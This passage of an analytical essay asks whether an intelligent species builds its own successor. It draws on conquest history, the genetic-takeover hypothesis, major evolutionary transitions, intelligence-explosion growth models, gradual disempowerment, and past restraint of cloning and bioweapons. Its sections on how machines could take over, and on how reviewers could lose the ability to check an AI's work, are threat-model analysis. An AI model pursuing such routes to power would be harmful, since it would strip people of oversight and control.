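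Taken at face value, the result supports the idea that competition makes societies bigger, but not that they keep growing. In the fitted equation, a society's size settles at a level that depends on farming and military technology, then fluctuates around it. With the published coefficients, a region that has farmed for 3,000 years and harvests a tonne per hectare settles at about 4.6 on a size scale where each point is a tenfold difference. Iron and cavalry raise this to 6.0, so societies become nearly 30 times as large before they level off. Turchin and colleagues put the usual upper limit on empires at about 3 million square kilometres for almost two millennia after the cavalry revolution, until gunpowder raised it, though the Mongols briefly ruled several times as much. Of the regions where farming was common by 500 BC, 23% had still produced no large state by AD 1500.

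Invention has a somewhat different explanation. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used the same databank to study what made military technology advance. World population helped to predict it, as Kremer would expect, and so did closeness to the Silk Routes and the earlier spread of iron and cavalry. The size and sophistication of the individual state had no detectable effect, so a large empire could still depend on foreigners for new weapons. Competition probably did more to make states adopt good weapons than to make them invent any, although the study doesn't separate invention from adoption.

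### Societies that turned back

If rivals keep societies innovating and expanding, a society without close rivals should be able to stop. Three well-known cases seem to show this, though each is more complicated than the popular version.

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages across the Indian Ocean, some with more than 20,000 men, and his ships reached East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages because they were expensive, civil officials disliked the eunuchs who ran the fleet, and the Mongols, who captured the emperor in 1449, were a more urgent danger. Rivalry on land thus helped end the expansion at sea, and the court had no naval rival to give it a reason to resume. By contrast, when the king of Portugal turned down Columbus, he could take his plan to Spain.

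The retreat applied to one government programme more than to Chinese society. Merchants and smugglers kept sailing, the court relaxed its ban on private sea trade in 1567, and Ming armies copied Portuguese cannon within a few years of meeting them. A foreign competitor, Britain, did eventually exploit China's weakness at sea, but only in the war that began in 1839, four centuries after Zheng He's last voyage.

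Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the civil wars. After the Tokugawa family won those wars, its government restricted who could make guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this famous as an example of a society abandoning a superior weapon. Later historians, including David Howell, have pointed out that lords kept their arsenals and that villagers owned many guns, which they used against animals that damaged crops. Japan mainly stopped improving its guns, and its soldiers still had matchlocks long after European armies had adopted better designs.

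The restraint lasted about two and a half centuries because the Tokugawa controlled everyone in Japan who might have started an arms race and because no foreign power attacked. No modern weapons treaty can rely on that much control. Outside competition ended the restraint after an American squadron with steam warships arrived in 1853. Japanese lords rushed to buy modern rifles and artillery, and the Tokugawa government fell within 15 years.

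The Tasmanian case is about losing skills without meaning to. The sea separated Tasmania from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a population that Kremer puts at between 1,200 and 5,000 in 1500. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that Tasmanians then lost a series of useful technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. He explained this with a model in which each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky learners do better. Average skill changes in each generation by

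$$\Delta \bar z=-\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N),$$

where $N$ is the number of learners, $\alpha$ measures how much a typical copy loses and $\beta$ how widely copies vary. More learners means a better chance that someone will surpass the teacher. A skill with $\alpha/\beta=7$ needs about 620 learners to survive, and a harder one with $\alpha/\beta=9$ needs about 4,550. In this model a population of 2,000 would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the other, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

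In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both the model and the history. They point out that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and that population size makes no difference to skill in simulations where everyone does this. People can also make up for losing a gifted teacher by practising more. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that found no overall decline in Tasmanian technology, because Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes.

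The same work describes an experiment in which paper planes flew farther over successive "generations" when each newcomer could learn from one earlier maker, but not when newcomers could learn from two or four. Having more designs to look at may have overloaded people's memories. This is some evidence against Henrich's mechanism, but choosing between four paper planes is a poor model of learning among thousands of people over thousands of years. By contrast, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Population size probably matters in some settings, but it is much less clear whether it explains why the Tasmanians lost their tools.

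Isolation meant that if Tasmanians did lose a technique, no neighbour could reintroduce it or take advantage of its absence. British colonists arrived in 1803, and within a few decades violence, disease and forced removal had killed most of the Aboriginal population. Competition from the colonists destroyed the society before it could respond by innovating, although descendants of the survivors live in Tasmania today.

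### What Cortés and Pizarro had

Newcomers with better technology took over in Tasmania and many other places, and writers on AI sometimes use such conquests as a model for succession, as Daniel Kokotajlo does in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. These figures exclude most of the people who did the fighting, so they are weak evidence that a modest advantage can be enough to take over an empire.

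Technology mattered, but it was not enough by itself. Steel swords and armour made a Spanish soldier very hard to kill, and horses let a few men break up large formations. Still, in June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for generations. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

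Disease caused much of the damage. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan between the two Spanish attacks and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, had probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death set off the civil war. Europeans lacked this advantage in Asia and tropical Africa. Afonso de Albuquerque, the third of Kokotajlo's conquerors, faced Asian peoples who already had the same diseases. He captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, which gave Portugal ports and power at sea but no inland empire. In tropical Africa, where malaria killed many Europeans, they held little more than coastal forts until the nineteenth century.

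Organisation both helped and hindered the Spanish. Ships kept bringing them reinforcements, and Pizarro could follow Cortés's example of seizing the ruler, which was especially effective against the Incas because so much of their government depended on one man. But the conquerors were also divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and supporters of Pizarro's former partner murdered Pizarro in 1541.

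The role of allies is the most useful part of the analogy. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to use the Spaniards against an old enemy, and they kept some privileges for generations afterwards, but they ended up as subjects of the Spanish crown. A society can lose control through such bargains without deciding to give it up. The rest of the analogy applies less well, because the Aztecs did not create the Spaniards and the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. The conquest is therefore little evidence about whether greater intelligence brings power.

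People's ability to copy technology also matters. As Turchin and colleagues recount, the Comanches took up the horses that Spaniards had brought to North America and dominated the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century. The Hawaiian ruler Kamehameha used Western arms to unite his islands. Both had time to learn before a stronger power arrived. Humans facing a more capable kind of mind could copy its weapons, but perhaps not the ability that produced them.

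### The trouble with ladders

Anthropologists have a more basic objection to making predictions from this history. In the nineteenth century, Lewis Henry Morgan and others ranked societies on a ladder from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, with their own at the top. Colonial governments used this ranking to justify their rule. Franz Boas objected in 1896 that similar customs can have different histories, so a resemblance between two societies does not show that they are passing through the same stages. In *Social Evolution* (2009), Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who studies ideas about extraterrestrial civilisations, applied such objections to extrapolating from human history to other worlds. She cautioned that anthropology has no agreed law of social progress to support such extrapolation.

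There is strong evidence that societies do not all develop through the same stages. Fishing societies on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves without farming, and some hill peoples of South-East Asia seem to have moved away from states on purpose. One can also object that measures such as Seshat's count what states are good at, so a society that became freer or healthier without growing would not score higher.

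Societies can still trend toward complexity without all passing through the same stages. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have become more complex more often than they have become simpler, which fits a driven trend, though reversals are common. Even so, we might learn little from this trend about what a typical society wants. When an expanding state absorbs ten neighbours that were content to stay as they were, only the large state remains. Societies would then seem to have a general drive to expand, even if most never had one.

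## Has one system of inheritance ever replaced another?

One system of inheritance has probably replaced another at least once, when DNA took over from RNA, but this happened so long ago that the evidence is indirect. Such a replacement would be the closest precedent for succession by machines, which might not need human genes at all. When an empire absorbs its neighbours, by contrast, people still pass on their genes and customs much as their ancestors did.

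### How a takeover could work

The Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed *genetic takeover* to solve a puzzle about the origin of life. DNA needs elaborate machinery to copy and read it, so life presumably began with something simpler. But organisms that switched to a new genetic material would seem to need machinery that could still read their old genes. The web page *The Origin of Life* explains his solution, which is that the old genes can first make the new material for another purpose, so it need not be a modified version of the old one.

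A *replicator* is anything whose structure gets copied and whose differences pass to the copies. A takeover has four steps:

1. An old replicator makes a structure that is useful to it.
2. The structure begins to carry information that can be copied.
3. The structure takes over functions from the old replicator.
4. The old replicator becomes dispensable.

Cairns-Smith thought the old replicator was clay. Clay crystals grow in layers, and each new layer tends to repeat the defects of the layer below. In an interview for *Life's Crystal Code*, he compared the varying order of the layers to the sequence of base pairs in DNA. *Genetic Takeover*, a page on a personal website, gives an example of how selection could begin. If one pattern of defects happened to help form a protective organic coating, crystals with that pattern would last longer and leave more copies. Their organic products could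 then become more complex until some copied themselves and no longer needed the clay.

There is little evidence that any of this happened. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* reports that experiments have not supported the clay hypothesis and that an apparent confirmation failed to replicate. The web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith* quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who also found very little experimental support for clay but considered the principle of takeover sound. His view is reasonable, since none of the four steps depends on clay. But without better evidence, the clay hypothesis can show only how a takeover might work.

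The case for RNA as an earlier system of inheritance is much better. RNA can store information, as DNA does, and speed up chemical reactions, as proteins do. Most researchers therefore think that early life used RNA for both jobs. Cells still make the building blocks of DNA by modifying those of RNA, as one would expect if RNA-based life produced the first DNA.

Nobody can rerun the change from RNA to DNA, so Ma, Yu and colleagues simulated it in *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world* (2015). Their cells had RNA genes for several RNA enzymes, and the team added an enzyme that turned RNA's building blocks into DNA's. They assumed that DNA was 100 times less likely to break than RNA and was copied with a tenth as many errors.

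When the new enzyme was as active as the others, the whole population collapsed, because it used up material that the cells needed for their RNA enzymes. When it was 25 times less active, DNA and RNA chromosomes coexisted for a long time, but then cells without the enzyme began to take over. DNA overtook RNA only after the team made RNA harder to copy. In a later version with more genes, the cells could no longer survive without DNA. So a better replicator doesn't automatically replace the old one, and it can destroy both if it uses up what the old one needs too early. A machine economy would have the same problem if it wrecked the human economy before machines could make their own chips.

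RNA and DNA also use matching bases, so a cell can copy its existing genes from one into the other, which it could not do between clay and DNA. The change from genes to culture is more like the proposed change from clay to DNA, since a recipe for bread is not a translation of anyone's genes. Moving culture from brains to computers is more like the change from RNA to DNA, because a computer can store the recipe unchanged.

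### Steam engines and robots

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin among the Machines*, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He compared the small, delicate watches of his day with the bulky clocks they descended from. People kept the designs that worked, improved them and abandoned the rest, so machines could evolve without breeding or wanting anything. Butler predicted that people would end up like well-kept horses and dogs. He finished, at least half in jest, by calling for the destruction of every machine.

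Butler anticipated the objection that machines depend on people to reproduce. He replied that machines already helped to make machines, and that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he added that red clover depends on bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't evolve while people build them. It is a weaker argument that machines will take charge, because people, unlike bees, can decide to withhold their help.

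More than a century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec used Cairns-Smith's idea to argue that humans were already partway through a takeover. He presented the argument at a 1987 workshop and published it as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989). In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that genes defined our distant ancestors almost completely, whereas people now also rely on a fast-growing body of information in brains, libraries and computers. He said this culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but machines did more each year to maintain it. He expected the takeover to be complete when machines could manage their "own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help".

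In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec also forecast general-purpose robots with the brainpower of reptiles for 2000–2010, and robots that could reason like humans for 2030–2040. Progress has come in a different order, with programs that write essays and computer code arriving before robots that can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec had himself pointed out that reasoning was easier to automate than seeing and moving. Physical work is a large part of why people are still indispensable.

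### How far has it gone?

Moravec's argument combines a takeover of genes by culture with a takeover of human culture by machines. Neither is complete.

| Step | Genes to culture | Human culture to machines |
|---|---|---|
| The old replicator makes something useful | Met: brains that learn from others | Met: computers |
| It carries copyable information | Met, but copying is loose | Met for software, not for hardware |
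| It takes over functions | Partly: clothes do the work of fur | Partly: calculation, records, much programming |
| The old replicator is dispensable | Not met | Not met |

Loose copying is a serious problem for the idea that culture is a system of inheritance. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that culture is one only as a metaphor or an idealisation. A child who learns a song works out her own version from what she hears, and may change it to suit herself. Software fits the idea of a replicator better, since a computer can copy a file exactly a million times, but copying a program does not produce another computer to run it on.

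Making that computer depends on a large part of the world economy. An advanced chip spends about three months in a factory that costs billions of dollars. The factory relies on machines that use ultraviolet light to print extremely fine circuits, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, who need miners, lorry drivers and maintenance crews. Data centres also need electricity, so people must keep power stations and transmission lines working.

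Machines can take over part of the work of repair without making people dispensable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. Software restarted it with little human help in nearly every case, but couldn't replace broken chips.

Automating 99% of this work would still leave machines dependent on people if the remaining 1% were essential, but it could leave most people with very little bargaining power. A successor could also hold most of the influence and still need human workers, as the Mamluks needed Egyptian farmers. Succession therefore does not require a complete genetic takeover, and the continued need for human labour is only limited reassurance.

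### Can genes hold culture back?

In 1981 the biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson argued that natural selection on genes keeps culture "on a leash". Claire El Mouden and colleagues defended a version of this in 2014. They accept that an idea can spread even if it reduces the number of children people have. But if that happens often, they argue, genes that make people more selective about what they learn will leave more copies, so culture can't become completely independent of genes. *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015), a post on the blog On Memetics, quotes and criticises their argument.

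The argument is sound as long as culture has to pass through human brains, but the leash may be very slow. Suppose that a gene variant protects people from some harmful idea, so that each copy leaves $1+s$ times as many copies per generation as the alternative. If $p_t$ is the variant's share after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=(1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A variant with a 10% advantage, which is very large, needs about 96 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, or 2,400 years at 25 years per generation. With a 1% advantage it takes about 23,000 years, while computers have existed for less than a century.

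Culture can also change genes. After people in several parts of the world took up dairying, gene variants that let adults digest milk became common there. On Memetics also quotes the biologist Peter Richerson, who concludes that it is far from clear that genes control the process as one-sidedly as Lumsden and Wilson proposed.

The more fundamental reply is that selection against an outcome does not prevent it. Selection favoured dodos that survived, but dodos still went extinct. On Memetics compares culture to a parasite, and notes that avian malaria and bird pox probably wiped out many of Hawaii's native birds. A parasite is more likely to exterminate a host if it can also live in another species, and computers could be that other host for culture. If machines could copy both the information and the hardware it runs on, genetic changes in how humans learn would not affect the copying. A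 takeover therefore requires only that culture can be copied without human genes. Machines can already copy files without humans, but they cannot yet copy factories, so for now genes still constrain culture.

### Old parts in new wholes

Extinction, as with the dodo, is only one possible outcome for the losing side. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) described a small number of events that changed how evolution itself works. As Rainey (2023) recounts in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, some of these *major transitions* changed how living things store and pass on information. In others, independent units became parts of a larger whole that reproduced as one. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe formed the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Szathmáry has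 since written with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels about AI systems that could evolve.

The old units often survive these changes. RNA still carries messages in every cell, and mitochondria still have some of their own DNA, but both have lost most of their independence. *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation* reports that the human mitochondrial genome has about 16,600 base pairs and genes for only 13 proteins. A mitochondrion needs around a thousand other proteins.

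Known cases like these are biased towards survivors, so they don't show that old units usually survive. Biologists know about mitochondria because they still exist. If clay genes ever existed and then vanished, they would have left little or no trace.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, thinks humans and AI could go through a major evolutionary transition together. For natural selection to act on human–AI pairs as units, the pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. AI systems don't have offspring, but Rainey argues that an outside rule could make up for this.

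His team tested such a rule on bacteria. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green cells, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. The faster-growing green cells took over every community when the team chose at random, but when it chose the yellowest, both colours were still there after 35 rounds. In computer models of similar communities, the partners eventually evolved ways of keeping the balance after the rule was gone, but the bacteria had not yet done so.

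For humans, the rule might be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and its contents to be copied to their children's devices. Families with a more successful combination of genes and AI would then leave more descendants with the same combination. Rainey considers the objection that people also inherit hammers. He replies that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so people and AI could become dependent on each other much faster.

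Inheritance is a bigger difficulty than the comparison with hammers. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got the microbes only from their mothers and acquired none later. AI is passed on very differently, since companies send the same update to millions of unrelated customers. A daughter's assistant may be much more like her classmate's than like the one her mother had at the same age.

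In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at Montpellier, proposed a version in which AI does not have to reproduce. In the opening of their essay, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine AI spread through society as a single "nonreplicating" system. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI became the centre for information. The early signs it lists are AI's influence on matters such as partner choice and education, and people's growing reliance on it. These signs show dependence, which is not enough to make humans and AI one evolutionary individual, since people also depend on electricity without forming such an individual with the power grid.

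Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) largely concedes this. He places today's language models in a category of systems that persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce. They can change which people do well, but do not by themselves create a new unit of selection. The paper mainly adds the idea of an *autogenic* transition, in which the new component comes from within the lineage instead of from an independent partner. Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can produce a new evolving population from its own parts. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as cells in one animal's body and now spread between animals. Those tumours remained harmful to their hosts, so they do not show that an autogenic transition would lead to a partnership.

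Two of Rainey's routes could produce one. AI systems might reproduce and evolve on their own, then become tied to humans, or parents might pass AI on to their children. He also suggests that a business could encode its routines and training in AI, copy them to a new site and recruit staff there, much as a fast-food chain opens another branch. This seems more plausible than a law about children's devices, because a business can copy itself in months and has a commercial reason to do so. However, the business could replace its staff, so their reproduction need not be tied to its own.

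If humans and AI did form a composite, the humans would not necessarily control it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that in the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion. Humans could end up like mitochondria even though they made the AI. That would be succession by absorption, provided that the composite was an intelligence. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to count as a single mind.

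The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions for a transition, not predicting one. It would still count against his idea if children kept getting their AI from companies and switching when a better one came out, or if the choice of AI had no lasting effect on how many descendants people left. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* adds a stricter requirement, that the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently. Humans have not lost it. The Amish, for example, avoid much modern technology, and their population is growing fast.

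## Would an intelligent species build its own successor?

Machines can't yet maintain and reproduce themselves, so a machine takeover depends on someone building machines that can. Richard Sutton thinks that somebody will, and that either these machines or humans with AI-enhanced minds will then take charge. In 2025 he gave Patel this argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
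2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Step 1 is true, but people who disagree about almost everything can still agree to give up one technology. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. When emissions of one of them rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists sampled the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI agreement would be harder to reach, because industry had affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals and no army wanted them. Still, the protocol shows that restraint doesn't require a world government. Some intelligent species might also have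 a world government, which could forbid building a successor, much as the Tokugawa family restricted gunmaking throughout Japan.

Step 2 is a stronger claim than the argument needs, because intelligence can be produced without anyone understanding how it works. Evolution produced human brains this way, and engineers now train large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text) whose inner workings they mostly can't explain. Brains show that matter can be intelligent, so no law of physics rules out building an intelligence. Sutton told Patel that language models are the wrong approach, because they imitate what people wrote instead of learning from the results of their own actions. If he is right, success may take longer, but the species only has to survive and keep doing research until it succeeds.

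The game of Go provides some evidence for step 3. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, so the human level was no special barrier in Go. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing millions of games. Machines may pass humans much later in fields such as economic policy, where that much practice is impossible.

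### Do the cleverest end up in charge?

Intelligence seems to help people gain power, but the most intelligent people don't always hold the most. For decades, nearly all young Swedish men took the same tests of cognitive ability and leadership when the army called them up. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) matched the results to the men who later held office. Politicians scored higher than the population they represented, and higher than their own brothers, so family background doesn't explain the gap. Members of parliament scored higher than local councillors, but doctors scored higher than either on the cognitive test.

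Renée Adams and colleagues (2018) used the same tests to study chief executives in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* The median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, but hardly any of the men who scored that high ran a large company. Intelligence is even less closely linked to wealth. Jay Zagorsky (2007) followed several thousand Americans and found that people with higher IQ scores earned more but, other things being equal, were not detectably wealthier.

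These studies support a tendency but don't come close to showing that the outcome is inevitable. They also compare people only with each other, and an AI could be much further ahead of a person than a clever politician is ahead of an average voter. It could also copy itself. An AI system can't currently vote, own shares or hold office, however, so it can exercise power only through people who let it. That limit may be less reassuring than it sounds, because Swedish parties and voters freely chose able candidates, and people might choose able machines for the same reason.

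Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, objected to the whole argument in a 2023 discussion with Sutton. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is wrong about species, since people hunted Steller's sea cow and the great auk to extinction. It is more plausible about human groups, because conquerors such as Cortés were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. But a successor could take power without exterminating anyone, so even a correct version of the objection would not refute step 4.

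### One biological civilisation in a million?

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick made an argument similar to Sutton's, but about every civilisation in the universe rather than just humanity. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) starts from what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution, so "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He thinks a society that declines to improve its intelligence endangers itself, because others will overtake it.

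Dick combines this principle with three premises:

1. The oldest civilisations could be several billion years old.
2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

He concludes that a civilisation which lasts more than about 1,000 years after inventing computers will almost certainly have become "postbiological", with machines as its main form of intelligence. His estimate that only one civilisation in a million is biological comes from dividing two lengths of time. If the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and civilisations can last a billion, then at any given moment the biological share is

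$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The result depends heavily on the assumption that no long-lived civilisation stays biological. If a fraction $s$ of them stay biological for the whole billion years, the biological share of civilisations is roughly $s+(1-s)/1{,}000{,}000$. With $s$ at just 1%, that is about one in a hundred, or 10,000 times Dick's figure. The biological share is also higher, at about one in a thousand, if every civilisation makes the transition but machine civilisations last only a million years.

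The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the Intelligence Principle, which Dick admits has little support. He writes that "a widely accepted theory or mechanism of cultural evolution is lacking", so he extrapolates from current trends. Some of those trends fit his principle only loosely. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy and early childhood lowers intelligence, and iodised salt prevents it for a few cents per person a year. Switzerland began using it in 1922, but as late as 1990 only about a fifth of the world's households had it. Most do now, but societies adopted it much more slowly than one would expect if improving intelligence were a central driving force.

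### Succession that nobody chooses

A species could also produce a successor without deciding to. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described one way this could happen. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would need to build only the first machine, and they might build it to cure diseases or make money.

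Whether progress would really explode depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Charles Jones's equation, technology grows at the rate $g\,p/A^{1-\phi}$, and a higher $\phi$ means that earlier discoveries help more with later ones. Now let $A$ stand for the quality of AI, and let AI do the research, so that better AI amounts to more researchers ($p=cA$, where $c$ is a constant). This gives

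$$\text{growth rate of AI}=\frac{g\,cA}{A^{1-\phi}}=g\,c\,A^{\phi}.$$

If $\phi$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process. If $\phi$ is −0.5, the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

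Computer chips suggest that $\phi$ can be high. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over that time the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly a millionfold, which implies a $\phi$ of about 0.8. For the American economy as a whole, though, their estimates imply a value far below zero. Doubling a chip's transistors also doesn't make it twice as good at research, so neither figure applies directly to AI.

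The equation also leaves out physical limits. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists some: researchers may have to retrain each new model from scratch, and experiments use a lot of computing power however clever the experimenter is. It concludes that none of these is decisive and that progress in AI software could speed up by about ten times. An AI might also decline to build a stronger one that it couldn't control, as in a model by the economist Joshua Gans.

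Good's machine improves itself, but Preston Estep, of the Mind First Foundation, thinks that people are already doing most of what a power-seeking AI would do for itself. He accepts that today's language models have no final goal of their own and serve their users' goals. But companies guard the models against theft and tampering, raise money for them, buy chips and electricity to run them, and make each version more capable than the last. Estep uses the term "instrumental succession" for the gradual transfer of these activities, and of the decisions behind them, from people to the AI. He compares it to a car whose self-driving system learns from a human driver and takes over bit by bit, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

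Estep's main evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This shows that Anthropic quickly delegated work to Claude, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic delegated decisions, because Estep also reports that engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. Farmers similarly spend heavily to feed, protect and improve their cattle without giving them any say in the farm. The comparison fails if the AI becomes so much better than its reviewers that they can't tell good work from bad, because they would then be approving decisions that the AI had in effect already made.

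Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to use it, and people lose their bargaining power even if every AI does what its owner asks. Governments that can pay their armies with oil revenue are a rough precedent. They need little from their citizens, and many are unresponsive to them.

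People could lose their bargaining power without losing their influence, since they would still own the AI companies and still have votes. Norway, for example, was an established democracy when it struck oil and remained one. But ownership and voting rights depend on courts, police and officials to enforce them, and under gradual disempowerment AI does much of that work too. The argument for gradual disempowerment is stronger as an account of how people could lose influence than as a forecast that they will, because they would have decades of elections in which to notice and object. They would have far less time if AI improved as quickly as Good expected.

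### A hundred builders

Many people find succession hard to avoid because so many groups could start it. Suppose that 100 groups could try to build a successor and each has only a 5% chance of doing so. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{100}=99.4\%.$$

Each group can truthfully say that it will probably not build a successor, but it is almost certain that someone will.

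But the calculation assumes the groups are independent, and anything that affects them all at once can change the answer completely. Building a successor might be so expensive that few groups could afford it. The groups might all rely on the same supplier of advanced chips, so that inspectors monitoring the supply would stop either all of them or none. Or they might all obey a treaty that makes each attempt much less likely.

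| Situation | Chance that at least one group builds a successor |
|---|---|
| 100 independent groups, 5% each | 99.4% |
| Only 3 groups can afford to try, 5% each | 14.3% |
| Chip monitoring has a 50% chance of stopping everyone; if it fails, each group has a 10% chance | 50% |
| A treaty cuts each group's chance to 0.1% | 9.5% |

In the chip-monitoring case, each group's overall chance of success is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds has halved because the groups now tend to fail together.

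The longer any of these barriers has to last, the more likely it is to fail. If the treaty leaves a 9.5% risk in every decade, the risk over a century is 63%. Costs also fall as methods improve, so if three groups can afford a project today, hundreds might be able to in 20 years. A barrier can therefore prevent succession permanently only if people keep strengthening it or find a way to make an unwanted successor harmless.

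### Technologies that people held back

People have restrained several powerful technologies, with varying success. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human babies. In 2002 a company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but never provided proof. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so scientists could probably make the method work in humans, though many pregnancies would fail. No case of human cloning has been confirmed. The bans have been easy to keep because very few people want a clone, and a country without clones gives up no money or military strength.

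Germline editing, which changes genes that pass to later generations, is more attractive because it could prevent inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third edited child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has confirmed another case since, but the restraint may be weakening. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for embryo-editing research.

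Biological weapons are a better comparison with AI because military rivals had reasons to cheat. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and most countries later joined the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. The convention has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

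The rules on cloning and germline editing have worked well by ordinary standards, with at most a handful of violations in decades. A ban on building a successor would have to work much better. He Jiankui's germline editing experiment affected only three children, but a single successor that could improve and copy itself might outgrow everyone who had kept to the rules.

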